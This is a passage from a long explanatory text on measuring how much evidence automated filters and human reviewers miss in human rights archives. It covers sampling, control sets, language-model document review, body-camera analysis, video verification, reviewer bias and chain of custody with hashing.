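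The same difficulty applies to any rare kind of evidence within a larger category. Suppose the archive contains 10,000 relevant videos, and 20 of them show a commander giving orders. The filter misses all 20, perhaps because they show no explosions. This lowers overall recall by only 0.2 percentage points, and a random sample of 3,000 discards has about a 6% chance of including any of them. The staff would probably report a recall of around 90%, which would be correct, but the archive would have lost the evidence most useful for convicting a senior officer.

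An archive is more likely to find missed evidence if it samples more heavily where it suspects misses, such as among items that scored just below the cutoff or footage from the days around a known massacre. It then has to weight the results, because the sample no longer represents the discards as a whole. Targeted sampling also depends on guesses about where the misses are, so it is best to choose part of the sample purely at random.

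A team can also go wrong by using the same sample to improve the filter and to measure it. If staff find three misses, retrain the filter until it catches them and then check the sample again, they will find no misses, even if the filter has learned nothing except those three items. Drawing new samples until one contains no misses is no better. With 1,000 relevant items among the discards, each sample of 3,000 has a 4% chance of containing none, so a team that drew ten samples would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one with no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the team to finalize both the filter and the audit rules before anyone looks at the audit's results.

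### Control sets and stopping rules

Lawyers have dealt with these problems for longer than human rights archives have. In large lawsuits they use *technology-assisted review*, in which a model learns from people's decisions about some documents and ranks or classifies the rest. To measure how well this works, they often set aside a *control set*, a random sample of the collection that experts label and nobody uses for training. The model's recall on the control set estimates its recall on the whole collection.

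At a prevalence of 1%, a control set of 3,000 items would contain about 30 relevant ones. If the filter selected 27 of them, its estimated recall would be 90%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 98%. This estimate is slightly less precise than one from sampling 3,000 discards, but the staff can build the control set before they review anything and use it to compare several filters or cutoffs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the control set would be nearly useless because it would contain only about three relevant items.

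Reviewers also need a rule for when to stop. In *continuous active learning*, the model updates as reviewers make decisions, and they next review the documents it ranks as most likely to be relevant. They find many relevant documents at first, then few. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, use the rate at which reviewers find relevant documents as a guide to whether more review is worthwhile.

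This is reasonable when the concern is cost, but relevant items of a kind the model has not learned to recognise may still lie further down, as with Mtriage's ranked list. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari discuss a more cautious rule, which Callaghan and Müller-Hansen devised for scientific literature reviews. Under this rule, reviewers stop only when a statistical test shows that their results would be very unlikely if recall were still below their target.

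Most stopping rules aim at a target recall of this kind. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when reviewers have enough evidence to answer their question. In tests on medical reviews of diagnostic test accuracy, its rules gave results comparable to target-recall rules, and reviewers examined substantially fewer documents. An investigator who only needs to establish which day a hospital was hit could work this way, since the fortieth video of the same explosion adds little. The approach would be poor for finding evidence that helps the accused, because a single video can contradict all the others.

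### Language models as document reviewers

The standard evidence for technology-assisted review comes from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which used 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. In 2011, Grossman and Cormack compared the results of software-assisted teams on five topics with those of lawyers and law students who had reviewed samples by hand. Relevant documents were about as rare as war crimes evidence, with a prevalence of 0.3% to 1.5%. The assisted teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection and had an average recall of 77% and precision of 85%, against 59% and 32% for the manual reviewers. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant. Cormack had belonged to one of the assisted teams, so the comparison was not disinterested, but it did a lot to weaken the assumption that having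 people read everything was the best method.

Those systems needed people to train or tune them for each new topic, whereas a language model can start from a written description of what counts as relevant. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) tested language models on a related task, checking lawyers' invoices for charges that broke billing rules. The best models had an F-score of 81% on individual invoice lines, while the best group of human reviewers had 43%. An F-score combines precision and recall into one number, so it doesn't show whether the people missed bad charges or objected to good ones.

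The American law firm Redgrave ran a closer test in 2026, with 45,004 documents from lawsuits over opioid painkillers. Documents counted as relevant only if they showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for certain federal rules. One review used aiR, a language-model tool from the company Relativity. The other used 24 human reviewers and an older Relativity tool that learns from reviewers' decisions. An expert then labelled a random 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results and judged 73 relevant. Measured against these labels, aiR had a recall of 88% (95% interval 78–94%) and the human team had 64% (52–75%). Precision was 29% for aiR and 39% for the team.

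Keeling, the study's lead author, emphasises in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, that aiR took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time and the other review took 1,123 hours. He also reports an elusion of 1% for aiR and 3% for the other review. The 3% figure shows how reassuring elusion can look, since that review had missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and argue that this comparison was unfair. In the older process, a document had to get past both the software and the human reviewers, whereas aiR's selections counted without any human check. When they applied the same conditions to both tools, they found the following recall:

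| Who made the final decision | aiR | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 87.7% | 97.2% |
| Human reviewers, from what the software selected | 59.5% | 64.4% |

The headline comparison was between the top left figure and the bottom right one. The older tool's 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the tool sent reviewers 76% of the collection, while aiR's precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 22%. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two tools are comparable once one allows for such trade-offs. They also tested their own 2016 method, which roughly matched aiR after learning from 2,000 decisions by the human reviewers. It ran in seconds on ordinary hardware, after up to an hour of preparing the documents. Unlike aiR, it also estimated its own recall at every possible cutoff, so users could choose where to stop. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in their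 method's success, as Keeling's hosts have in aiR's, but an archive with little money could use theirs.

The human team had checked its discards. *Gen AI TAR*, an article by Cameron in the legal technology press, reports that this standard check indicated a recall of 100%, while the expert's sample of the whole collection indicated 64%. The table shows that the software had passed on nearly all the relevant documents and the reviewers had then rejected about a third of them, which explains most of the gap. A sample of unopened discards can measure what the filter missed, but not what reviewers opened and wrongly rejected. Measuring end-to-end recall requires a sample of the whole collection, which someone other than the original reviewers should judge.

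Even then, recall depends on who judges relevance. The expert and the human reviewers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman point out that such disagreement is common between professionals and doesn't mean that either side was unreasonable. The expert also changed ten of his own decisions when the researchers showed him aiR's reasons for flagging 151 documents that he had marked as irrelevant. Keeling interprets this as the software helping an expert find what he had missed. Cameron replies that nobody checked whether aiR's reasons were right or merely persuasive, and that the researchers tested only for errors in one direction. Without a second expert, the study can't settle which of them is right.

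The result is encouraging for archives, but it covers only one case and one set of prompts. Because the lawsuits were so widely publicized, a language model might do worse on a conflict few people have written about. An archive of intelligence files in Arabic would have to measure recall on its own documents, but it could use the same design: a random sample, an expert who can't see the software's decisions, and a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in the result.

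### The Rio body-camera footage

On 28 October 2025, about 2,500 police officers raided two low-income areas of Rio de Janeiro, officially to arrest suspected members of a drug-trafficking gang. The operation left 122 people dead, including two children and five officers, making it the deadliest documented one-day police operation in Brazilian history. Human Rights Watch presents its year-long investigation in *A Strategy of Death* (2026) and explains in *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) how researchers used AI to analyse the police body-camera footage.

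Between March and June 2026, the researchers received nearly two terabytes of material from Brazilian officials, including 8,800 pages of investigative records, autopsies of the 122 victims and thousands of hours of video. The text of Human Rights Watch's methods article and its main investigation both give the video's length as 4,400 hours, but the narration of a video in the methods article gives it as "nearly 4,000". *Inteligência artificial a serviço dos direitos humanos* (2026), the Portuguese version of the methods article, still contained both numbers after an update on 3 November. Human Rights Watch also says one person would need about half a year to watch everything without a break, which fits either figure, since 4,400 hours is 183 days and 4,000 hours is 167.

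The researchers first used models and custom software to synchronise recordings from nearly 500 officers, map where the officers had been, and search for gunshots and signs of camera tampering. They could then search the footage on one platform and follow the raid as a single event instead of opening thousands of separate recordings.

In one recording from an alleyway, a large group of officers walks past, and the officer wearing the camera then quickly covers it. He or a colleague warns the others that the team has a camera. Human Rights Watch says his reason for covering it is unclear, but prosecutors later charged him with tampering. The researchers trained a model to find similar moments when something covered the lens while the camera was still recording.

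Another officer struggled to pick the lock on a home. Once he had it open, he took off his camera and left it unattended for more than an hour, presumably while he was inside. The software did not flag this recording at first because the lens was uncovered, so the researchers trained a second model to find "stale scenes", in which the picture stays the same for a long time. They eventually documented more than 250 camera obstructions. These consistently occurred when a recording would have mattered most, during arrests and shootouts or as officers entered homes.

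Both officers prevented their cameras from recording what they did next, but the two methods look completely different on video. The covered-lens model could have found every covered lens in the collection, and scored perfectly on a control set of covered lenses, while missing every abandoned camera. The researchers could correct the problem only because they had come across an abandoned camera and recognised it as another way to avoid being recorded.

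The total of 250 is therefore a minimum, since neither model may be able to detect some kinds of obstruction. For example, if an officer left his camera facing a busy street, both models might miss it because the picture would be clear and moving. Random sampling could help put an upper limit on the number of such cases. The 4,400 hours of footage can be divided into 26,400 ten-minute segments. Suppose reviewers spent 50 hours watching 300 random segments that the models had not flagged and found no obstructions. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged segments, or about 260, could still contain one. This limit is loose given that the review would take a week, but it would rule out that the models had found only a small fraction of the obstructed footage.

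### Finding undocumented stops in New York

The New York Police Department's footage offers an unusual chance to measure how much a filter finds, because experts had already judged a set of encounters by hand. In 2013, a federal court ruled the department's practice of stopping and searching people in the street unconstitutional and appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. According to Voigt, Camp and colleagues in *Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning to Analyze Investigative Encounters*, officers record millions of videos of such encounters each year, but the regular audits and compliance meetings cover only a few hundred.

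The researchers used software to transcribe the recordings and trained models on what officers and civilians said. Retired judges had assessed whether 1,702 encounters were stops, and the monitor's team had done the same for 1,156. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026) reports that the models could classify encounters as stops with over 80% accuracy and recognise stops that officers had not properly documented with over 70% accuracy. By following the models' suggestions, reviewers could find over half of the undocumented stops known from manual audits while watching a quarter of the footage they would normally watch.

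A reviewer who watched a random quarter of the footage would expect to find a quarter of the undocumented stops, so the models roughly doubled what people found for the same effort. A monitor with a fixed number of staff should use them. But the three-quarters of the footage nobody watched could still contain almost half of the undocumented stops. A department that used the models to choose which videos to check, and then reported only the stops it had found, would make the problem look about half as large as it was.

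The researchers could calculate this recall only for known stops, which people had identified by examining the same encounters without the models' help. Any stops those people overlooked would not count as misses. Because the models work from language alone, they may have particular trouble with stops in which the officer says very little.

### Evidence lost before the filter runs

All these methods estimate how much relevant material remains in the collection, but some never reaches it because social media platforms delete what their own filters catch. *Challenges in Codifying Events Within Large and Diverse Data Sets* (Deutch, 2020) describes the effect on the Syrian Archive's collection. From 2017, under pressure from mostly Western governments to remove extremist content, YouTube and other platforms began using machine learning to flag videos. In 2019, YouTube removed 31.9 million videos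 of all kinds. Automated systems had flagged 87% of them for possible rule violations, and more than a third were removed before anyone had watched them.

A video of an execution can look much the same to software whether the killers posted it as propaganda or a witness posted it as evidence. Deutch reports that the removals shut down thousands of channels belonging to groups that documented abuses, including the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and the Aleppo Media Center. By May 2020, 343,339 of the YouTube videos in the Syrian Archive's collection (19.89%) were no longer publicly available on YouTube, up from 13.04% in April 2019. The share of tweets no longer available had risen from 6.78% to 12.51%. The archive has worked with platforms to restore hundreds of thousands of items.

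These percentages are several years old, and they describe only videos and tweets that the archive had saved in time. Nobody can calculate the same figure for material that disappeared before an archive could copy it. It may well be higher for the most graphic videos, which are the most likely to trigger a platform's filter within minutes. These losses reduce the share of evidence that investigators can find. If platforms removed 20% of relevant videos before any archive saved them, a filter with 90% recall would find only 72% of the relevant videos people had uploaded, although a sample of the discards would still show a recall of 90%.

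Comparing two independent collections can give a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose one archive saved 1,000 videos of a particular battle, another saved 800, and 600 were in both. The second archive had 60% of the first one's videos, so if it also saved 60% of all the videos, there were about 1,330 in total, and the two archives together are missing about 130. The real number is probably higher, because a video that a platform deletes within minutes is likely to be missing from both archives.

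Comparing collections cannot recover what nobody filmed. The Supreme Court had ordered Rio's police to wear body cameras, but according to Human Rights Watch, only 23% of the officers in the October raid wore one. The organisation reviewed either 4,000 or 4,400 hours of footage, none of which shows a killing.

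## How people verify what the filter passes on, and the errors they make

A high score from a filter means only that a video resembles something investigators are looking for, so people still have to verify it. The standard guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers "open source" material, meaning anything publicly available, from a Facebook post to a satellite image. Investigators examine the source, the file and the content, then check whether the three agree.

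### Verifying a video from Ghanfuda

The ICC's warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli concerns executions at seven sites in or near Benghazi, Libya. Bellingcat's *How a Werfalli Execution Site Was Geolocated* (2017) explains how the investigative group, with help from Twitter users, verified one of the execution videos. In the video, Werfalli orders the execution of twenty people, whom the caption calls terrorists from the Islamic State group.

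A Facebook user called Mohammed Al-Gali uploaded the execution video on 23 July 2017. It later disappeared from Facebook, but an archived copy survived. OHCHR advises investigators to call the earliest version they have the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier one or shared it by email or in a private group. Bellingcat originally wrote that Al-Gali might have filmed one or more of the videos discussed in its article. It corrected the article after he said he had only reshared the execution video from an earlier source. An investigator who had judged the video by Al-Gali's reputation would have assessed the wrong person.

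The file of a social media video often adds little. Platforms tend to convert what people upload, so any surviving metadata, such as a creation date, may describe the converted copy. The investigators had to rely mainly on what the video showed, which was mostly desert, with two sand tracks, some bushes and a white car. They stitched stills into a panorama and found buildings that are in view for less than a second, and a fence that appears later. (A filter that samples one frame per second could easily have missed the buildings.)

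A Twitter user pointed out that the sand was greyer than in most of Benghazi and looked like the sand southwest of the city. In that area the team found an abandoned Chinese construction project with hundreds of similar unfinished buildings. Al-Gali had posted three earlier videos of buildings like these, and the team first worked out where those were filmed. A fence in one video led to open ground where the tracks, bushes and hill matched the execution video.

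The place also settled the time of day. The long shadows fitted either early morning, if the camera faced south, or late afternoon, if it faced north. The landscape showed that it faced south, and Bellingcat put the time at about 6:37 am. The calculation starts from a simple relation:

tan(height of the sun in degrees) = height of the person / length of the shadow

At that time and place in mid-July, the sun is about 9 degrees above the horizon, so a person's shadow is roughly six times their height. The angle would have been almost the same three days earlier, so shadows could not establish the date, but satellite images could. Images from 11 and 14 July showed bare ground, while one from 17 July showed about fifteen dark spots where the bodies had lain, very likely bloodstains. This agrees with the video, in which Werfalli reads out an order for execution "today", 17 July. At a resolution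 of 30 centimetres, neighbouring stains could easily look like one, which may explain why there were only about fifteen spots for twenty people.

The satellite image is the most valuable evidence because it came from a company that had nothing to do with the video. The date Werfalli read out is weaker evidence, since anyone staging or misdating a video could have included it. Neither shows who gave the order. OHCHR warns that identifying a person from their features usually takes a trained forensic expert.

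Shadows can help date a video when investigators have other clues. In 2018 the BBC investigated a video of soldiers shooting two women and two young children in Cameroon. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *A master class in how to verify a video using digital tools*, the BBC's reporters first narrowed the period with two buildings, one whose walls went up after November 2014 and another that was demolished after February 2016. The length and direction of the shadows then pointed to a date between 20 March and 5 April 2015. Shadows alone could not have settled the date, because the sun follows nearly the same path for a couple of weeks in September, and both periods recur every year. Weather records can also rule out days.

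The last steps are review by a colleague and a statement of confidence. OHCHR recommends peer review only in a footnote, if circumstances and confidentiality allow, but it asks that reports state any gaps or uncertainties that could affect the findings. Bellingcat called the location it identified "a very strong match". By then it had found only four of the seven execution sites, so a genuine video can easily remain unverified for lack of landmarks.

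Verification takes time and training. The Cameroon investigation took three months (Poynter, 2018). The first open-source interns at the IIIM, the UN body for Syria, spent two months learning to search for, locate and date material and to analyse satellite images (*Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism*, 2026).

### What the filter still influences

The bushes and bloodstains used to locate and date the Ghanfuda video would match just as well if a filter had selected it by accident. Verification is therefore a check on the filter's false alarms, and a careful analyst can correct a wrong label or reject an old video reposted as new.

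Verification is much more vulnerable to the filter's misses. The team found the execution site through three other videos, one showing a view from a rooftop and two showing men digging up buried weapons. None showed a killing, so a filter for executions would probably have ranked all three low. Investigators who could search only the review pile might have had the execution video but been unable to tell where it was filmed. Recall would not measure this loss, because most definitions would count a view from a rooftop as irrelevant. An archive can reduce the problem with little extra work by letting analysts search the discarded videos by uploader, date and place during verification.

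Analysts may also receive the material in translation. OHCHR considers translation a form of evidence processing that investigators should document, and it warns of bias when algorithms process the material. A mistranslated date or unit name could lead an analyst to examine the wrong satellite image or identify the wrong barracks. Checking every translation against the recording requires people who know the language, and IIIM says that financial restrictions have limited its language staff. IIIM supports work in English, Arabic, German, Turkish and two varieties of Kurdish.

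McDermott Rees, Koenig and Murray (2021), in *Open Source Information's Blind Spot*, warn of human and technical bias both when investigators look for material and when they interpret it. Some crimes, regions and groups of people are more likely to go unnoticed from the start. Amnesty International's *Guide To Conducting Effective Online Inquiries (Part One)* (2021) includes their warning that a rush towards open source methods "may inadvertently silence some of the most marginalized populations".

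OHCHR gives the example of an online search for rape. Most results will probably concern attacks on women of reproductive age outside marriage, so the search may underrepresent rape within marriage and attacks on men, boys and older women. An investigator could verify every result correctly and still misjudge who the victims were. To counter this, OHCHR advises investigators to record their assumptions, consult people who know the coded language that survivors and perpetrators use, and consider what both incriminating and exonerating information would look like.

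### Disagreement and fakes

Footage of soldiers executing unarmed men near Mahibere Dego, in Ethiopia's Tigray region, offers a rare chance to see how closely analysts agree, because two teams checked it. Amnesty International's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) compares the work Amnesty did with CNN to that of a team from BBC Africa Eye, Bellingcat and Newsy. The two teams' estimated locations were about 250 metres apart.

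Both teams had matched the video's background to computer models of the mountains. The model in Google Earth seemed to miss any detail smaller than about 65 to 85 metres, and Amnesty International assumed that its heights could be wrong by 5.6 metres. The slope at the other team's location looked too steep, but the model might have been less accurate there. For one of the two places in the footage, Amnesty International tested how far the camera could have moved before the background stopped matching, and lowered its reported confidence as a result.

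For most purposes, the 250 metres didn't matter, because both teams had found the right general area. Amnesty International concedes that the extra precision was unnecessary. It would matter if a case depended on which army post had a view of the killings. The comparison covers only one difficult set of videos, so it can't show how often teams agree in general. The San Francisco and opioid lawsuits discussed earlier had much larger samples, but those samples covered judgements about relevance, which require a different skill.

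The Ethiopian military called the Mahibere Dego videos fabricated. Cameroon's government initially dismissed the shooting video as "fake news", but later told the BBC that seven soldiers were under arrest. Actual fakes are now much easier to make, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues found that people's overall accuracy in detecting synthetic media was not significantly better than chance. Video generators have improved since then, so an analyst's impression that a clip looks real should count for very little.

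Verification can do better than that because investigators look for evidence outside the video. But a match with the landscape is weaker evidence than it used to be, because someone could use real photographs to set an invented execution in a real valley, and every landmark would match. The bloodstains at Ghanfuda are more convincing because a forger would also have needed to put them in a satellite company's image or on the ground. A video from inside a cell has neither landmarks nor satellite images to support it, so investigators may have to depend on witnesses or on someone who can account for the original file.

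### Missing what is rare

Reviewers can also fail to recognise a relevant video, and the best-measured cause is the rarity of such videos. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching pictures miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with no time limit. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer has raised miss rates in various experiments from 10% to 30–40% or more.

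A meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications separated two possible explanations, that people become worse at telling targets from everything else, or that they demand more evidence before they say they have found one. It found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets apart, but a very large change, of 1.8 standard deviations, in how much evidence they demanded. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that the average may be somewhat inflated. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

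The most relevant test for archives is a hospital study of mammogram reading. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, in a laboratory, six of them read all 100 inserted cases, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

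The two conditions differed in more than how rare cancer was, since the radiologists knew the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful, because no patient's health was at stake. The 15 cancers the radiologists had missed in the clinic had shown visible signs, since all six readers found the same seven in the laboratory and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

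A filter reduces this problem because it makes relevant items more common in what people see. In the million-item example, relevant items make up 1% of the archive but 15% of the review pile. But if they make up only 0.1% of the archive, they make up only 1.8% of the pile, which is close to the rate in the clinic. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the relevant items in the same collections where the filter sends them the most false alarms. A filter's precision affects the quality of human review as well as the amount of work it takes.

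Even when the filter passes on plenty of relevant material, some kinds of evidence in it can be rare. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers who see explosions all day could likewise overlook the one video in which a commander gives orders. In continuous search, which is closer to watching footage, people also miss the rarer of two targets more often and notice it more slowly, according to *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*.

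How an archive should reduce misses of rare items depends partly on why people miss them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. If this holds for archives, shorter sessions and breaks should help a good deal. But searching for letters is duller than watching people being bombed, and an analyst's attention may drift for different reasons, including distress.

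Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "no" when they learned after every answer whether they were right. Archive reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how often they miss relevant items. There is also evidence that people who sort ambiguous items into categories without feedback drift the opposite way, including more borderline items as clear examples become rarer. A reviewer labelling "destruction of homes" might gradually start counting broken windows, which would add false alarms and make the labels inconsistent over time.

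Most remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that people missed fewer rare targets when researchers mixed in known targets and told people how they had done. The benefit depended on how often the known targets were of the same kind as the real ones, so an archive that inserted only videos of air strikes should not expect its staff to get better at noticing commanders.

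Even without this benefit, inserted videos would be useful for measuring how much reviewers miss. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine audits. If an archive put 50 known relevant videos into the review pile and staff identified 40 as relevant, their estimated recall would be 80%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The videos would need to be obscure enough that staff didn't recognise them, and as varied as the evidence the archive hopes to find.

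### When reviewers can see the filter's opinion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. Both forms could easily arise in an archive. A reviewer who sees the label "cluster munition" may look for reasons to confirm it, and one who sees red marks on a video's timeline may watch only the marked seconds.

Software has long marked suspicious areas on mammograms. *The message matters* (2024) reports that changing a computer's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers. An archive should therefore test how well its reviewers do with the display they will use, because the software's accuracy alone won't show this. The radiologists in the hospital study had computer markings available and still missed 30% of the cancers. That study did not compare readings with and without the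 markings, so it can't show whether the markings helped.

The expert in the opioid lawsuits changed ten decisions after reading the software's reasons. He may have corrected ten mistakes, or some of the reasons may have been persuasive but wrong. An archive can distinguish these cases by having reviewers write down what they see before the filter's label appears. If they then change their minds, both judgements are on record and someone else can decide which was right. This slows the work, so it makes most sense for a random sample and for videos likely to reach a court.

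### What a second reviewer adds

End-to-end recall is the filter's recall multiplied by the reviewers' recall, so if both are 90%, the whole process keeps 81% of the relevant items. With the hospital study's miss rates, a filter with 90% recall would give end-to-end recall of 79% when half of the items people see are relevant (0.9 × 0.88), and 63% when only 1% are (0.9 × 0.7). These figures are only illustrations, because the study tested people on mammograms rather than war footage, but they show how much reviewers' recall can vary with the share of relevant items.

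This calculation is exact if the reviewers' recall is measured on the items that the filter passed on. Measuring it on a random sample of the whole archive can give a different answer. Suppose the filter and the reviewers would each miss 10% of all relevant items. If they miss entirely different items, the process keeps 80%. If they miss the same blurred videos, it keeps 90%, because the filter has already removed the items the reviewers would have missed.

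Shared errors do more damage when one reviewer is supposed to back up another. Suppose each misses 20% of the relevant items in the pile, and an item survives if either of them recognises it. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from items that nobody on the team can recognise, perhaps because they are in an unfamiliar dialect. Both then miss about 11%. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share they both miss is

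*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The first term is what independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the penalty for having the same blind spots. In the dialect example, *ρ* is about 0.44. With a filter that has 90% recall, the results are as follows:

| Who reviews the pile | Relevant items they recognise | End-to-end recall |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 72% |
| Two with independent errors; either can accept an item | 96% | 86% |
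| Two with shared blind spots; either can accept an item | 89% | 80% |
| Two with independent errors; both must accept an item | 64% | 58% |

In the last row, a colleague checks only what the first reviewer accepted, which is a common form of quality control. It is a good way to catch a wrong location or a faked video, but it can only lower recall, because nobody rechecks the rejected items. An archive worried about missing evidence should also give the second reviewer a sample of the rejections. In this example, adding reviewers cannot raise end-to-end recall above 90%, because the filter has already discarded the other 10% of relevant items.

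Two reviewers are likely to share errors if they read the same translation, use the same maps or see each other's answers. The teams at Mahibere Dego used different mountain models, but Amnesty International found that the second model repeated some of the errors in Google Earth. If the teams had agreed to within ten metres, shared flaws in the terrain data might have explained some of that agreement. Both reviewers can also become more reluctant to say yes when what they are looking for is rare, which may partly explain why pairs did no better in Wolfe's experiment. A second reviewer helps most when they work separately from the first, know a different dialect or specialism, and start from the original recording.

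### Graphic footage as a limit on review

Adding a second reviewer also exposes another person to the footage. Filtering reduces the total amount each team must watch, but it makes what remains more distressing. If the relevant items in the million-item example are the violent ones, reviewers see about fifteen times as much violence per hour in the review pile as in the unsorted archive. This higher concentration should help them notice evidence, but it also gives them less relief between upsetting videos, so an archive can't assume that staff will keep up the same pace all day.

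OHCHR advises investigators to turn off the sound on first viewing, because much of the emotional force is in the audio. It also advises them to use small screens, cover the violent part of a picture when studying its surroundings, and avoid working late at night. It recommends working in pairs rather than alone, partly because colleagues may notice changes in someone's sleep or behaviour that the person doesn't recognise or want to admit. According to McBrien, in 2021 Mnemonic used several of these methods, organised therapy sessions for staff who needed them, and was developing tools to blur faces and other graphic details.

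The case for blurring software is strong when the task is to work out where a video was filmed. Investigators found the Ghanfuda site from buildings, a fence, bushes and tracks, all of which they could have studied with the victims hidden. Blurring by default would spare the many people who handle a video briefly, such as volunteers comparing skylines, from seeing a killing unnecessarily.

But the investigators in the same case also needed some of what such tools would remove. They compared the positions of the bodies with the stains on the satellite image, and Werfalli spoke the date aloud, so a reviewer with the sound off would have missed it. In other cases the evidence may be a wound, a face or a badge on the sleeve of someone standing over a body. Blurring software acts as another filter within each picture and can make both kinds of mistake. It can leave a body uncovered and shock a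 reviewer who expected protection, or it can cover too much and may hide evidence without the reviewer knowing.

A reasonable compromise is to blur a working copy, keep the original unaltered, and let reviewers remove the blur when they have a reason to. At least one trained person should watch the whole video unblurred, with sound, before anyone decides that it contains nothing useful. This still exposes somebody to the footage, and in an archive with a small team it may be the same few people each time.

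## Chain of custody from upload to courtroom

Reviewers who blur, translate or enlarge a video should work on a copy, because a court may later need to know that nobody has changed the original. To show this, the prosecution needs a chain of custody, which is much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct. In the earlier example, where a resident of a shelled town posts a video on Telegram, the record starts when an archive's crawler downloads the file.

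### From download to exhibit

The crawler also records the web address and the time of the download, and it computes the file's hash before anyone opens it. Under SHA-256, a widely used standard, a hash is a string of 64 characters, and even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different string. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence produces a hash that begins ef537f25.

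If the archive keeps the hash only on its own computers, anyone who can alter the video may also be able to replace the hash. To guard against this, the archive can get a *trusted timestamp*. It sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the current time, signs the two together with a secret key and returns the result. Anyone can later check the signature and confirm that a file with that hash existed by that time. The service never receives the video, so this also works for confidential material. However, the timestamp gives only the latest possible date for the video, and the resident could have filmed the shelling a day or a year earlier.

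The archive then stores the original where staff can't overwrite it. A subtitled or blurred copy has its own hash, so the archive has to record which original the copy came from and how it was edited. An access log records who opened, copied or exported each file, and when.

Someone could tamper with the log too. Quick (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, proposes that the court require logs with cryptographic chaining, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

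*hash*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ, *hash*ₙ₋₁)

If someone rewrites an entry in the log, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controlled the whole log could still recalculate them all, so the archive should regularly send the latest hash to the timestamping service. Even then, the log covers only what the software can detect, so an employee could photograph the screen without creating an entry.

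When the archive gives the video to a prosecutor, both compute the hash and check that the results match. If the case reaches the ICC, the file must also comply with the court's *Unified Technical protocol ("E-court Protocol")*. Under the version filed in May 2023, a party that wants to play a video in court converts it to a standard format, such as an MP4 file at 2 megabits per second. Whoever collected the original remains responsible for preserving it. The judges may therefore watch a compressed copy whose hash can't match the original's, and they rely on document numbers to connect the two. If the party shows only an excerpt, the picture should display the time codes of the full recording.

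The protocol also gives each item a "main date", which for most electronic files is the last-modified date. For the Telegram video, that may be the day the crawler downloaded it. An investigator who narrowed a search to the week of the shelling could then miss the video, even though its custody record was perfect.

The court keeps its own records once a case is under way. For the trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, its administrators proposed a single platform with an auditable trail of submissions and revisions, according to the Daily Tribune's *ICC Registry files trial management framework in Duterte case* (2026).

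### What a matching hash proves

Suppose that three years after the download, the prosecutor's file still has the hash that the archive first recorded. This is very strong evidence that nobody has changed the file in those three years. It is no evidence at all about what happened earlier:

| What happened to the resident's video | Do the hashes match? |
|---|---|
| Someone cut ten seconds after the archive hashed it | No |
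| Someone cut ten seconds before posting it | Yes |
| Actors staged the shelling | Yes |
| The caption named the wrong town | Yes |
| A lawyer converted the file to play it in court | No |

Only verification can uncover an early cut, a staged scene or a false caption. A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because converting a file also changes its hash. Platforms convert uploads, so copies of the same video from Telegram and Facebook will usually have different hashes.

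The hashing method also matters. The ICC's 2023 protocol specifies MD5, an older standard. People can deliberately create two different files with the same MD5 hash. Quick cites Flame, malware discovered in 2012 whose makers exploited this weakness to forge digital signatures.

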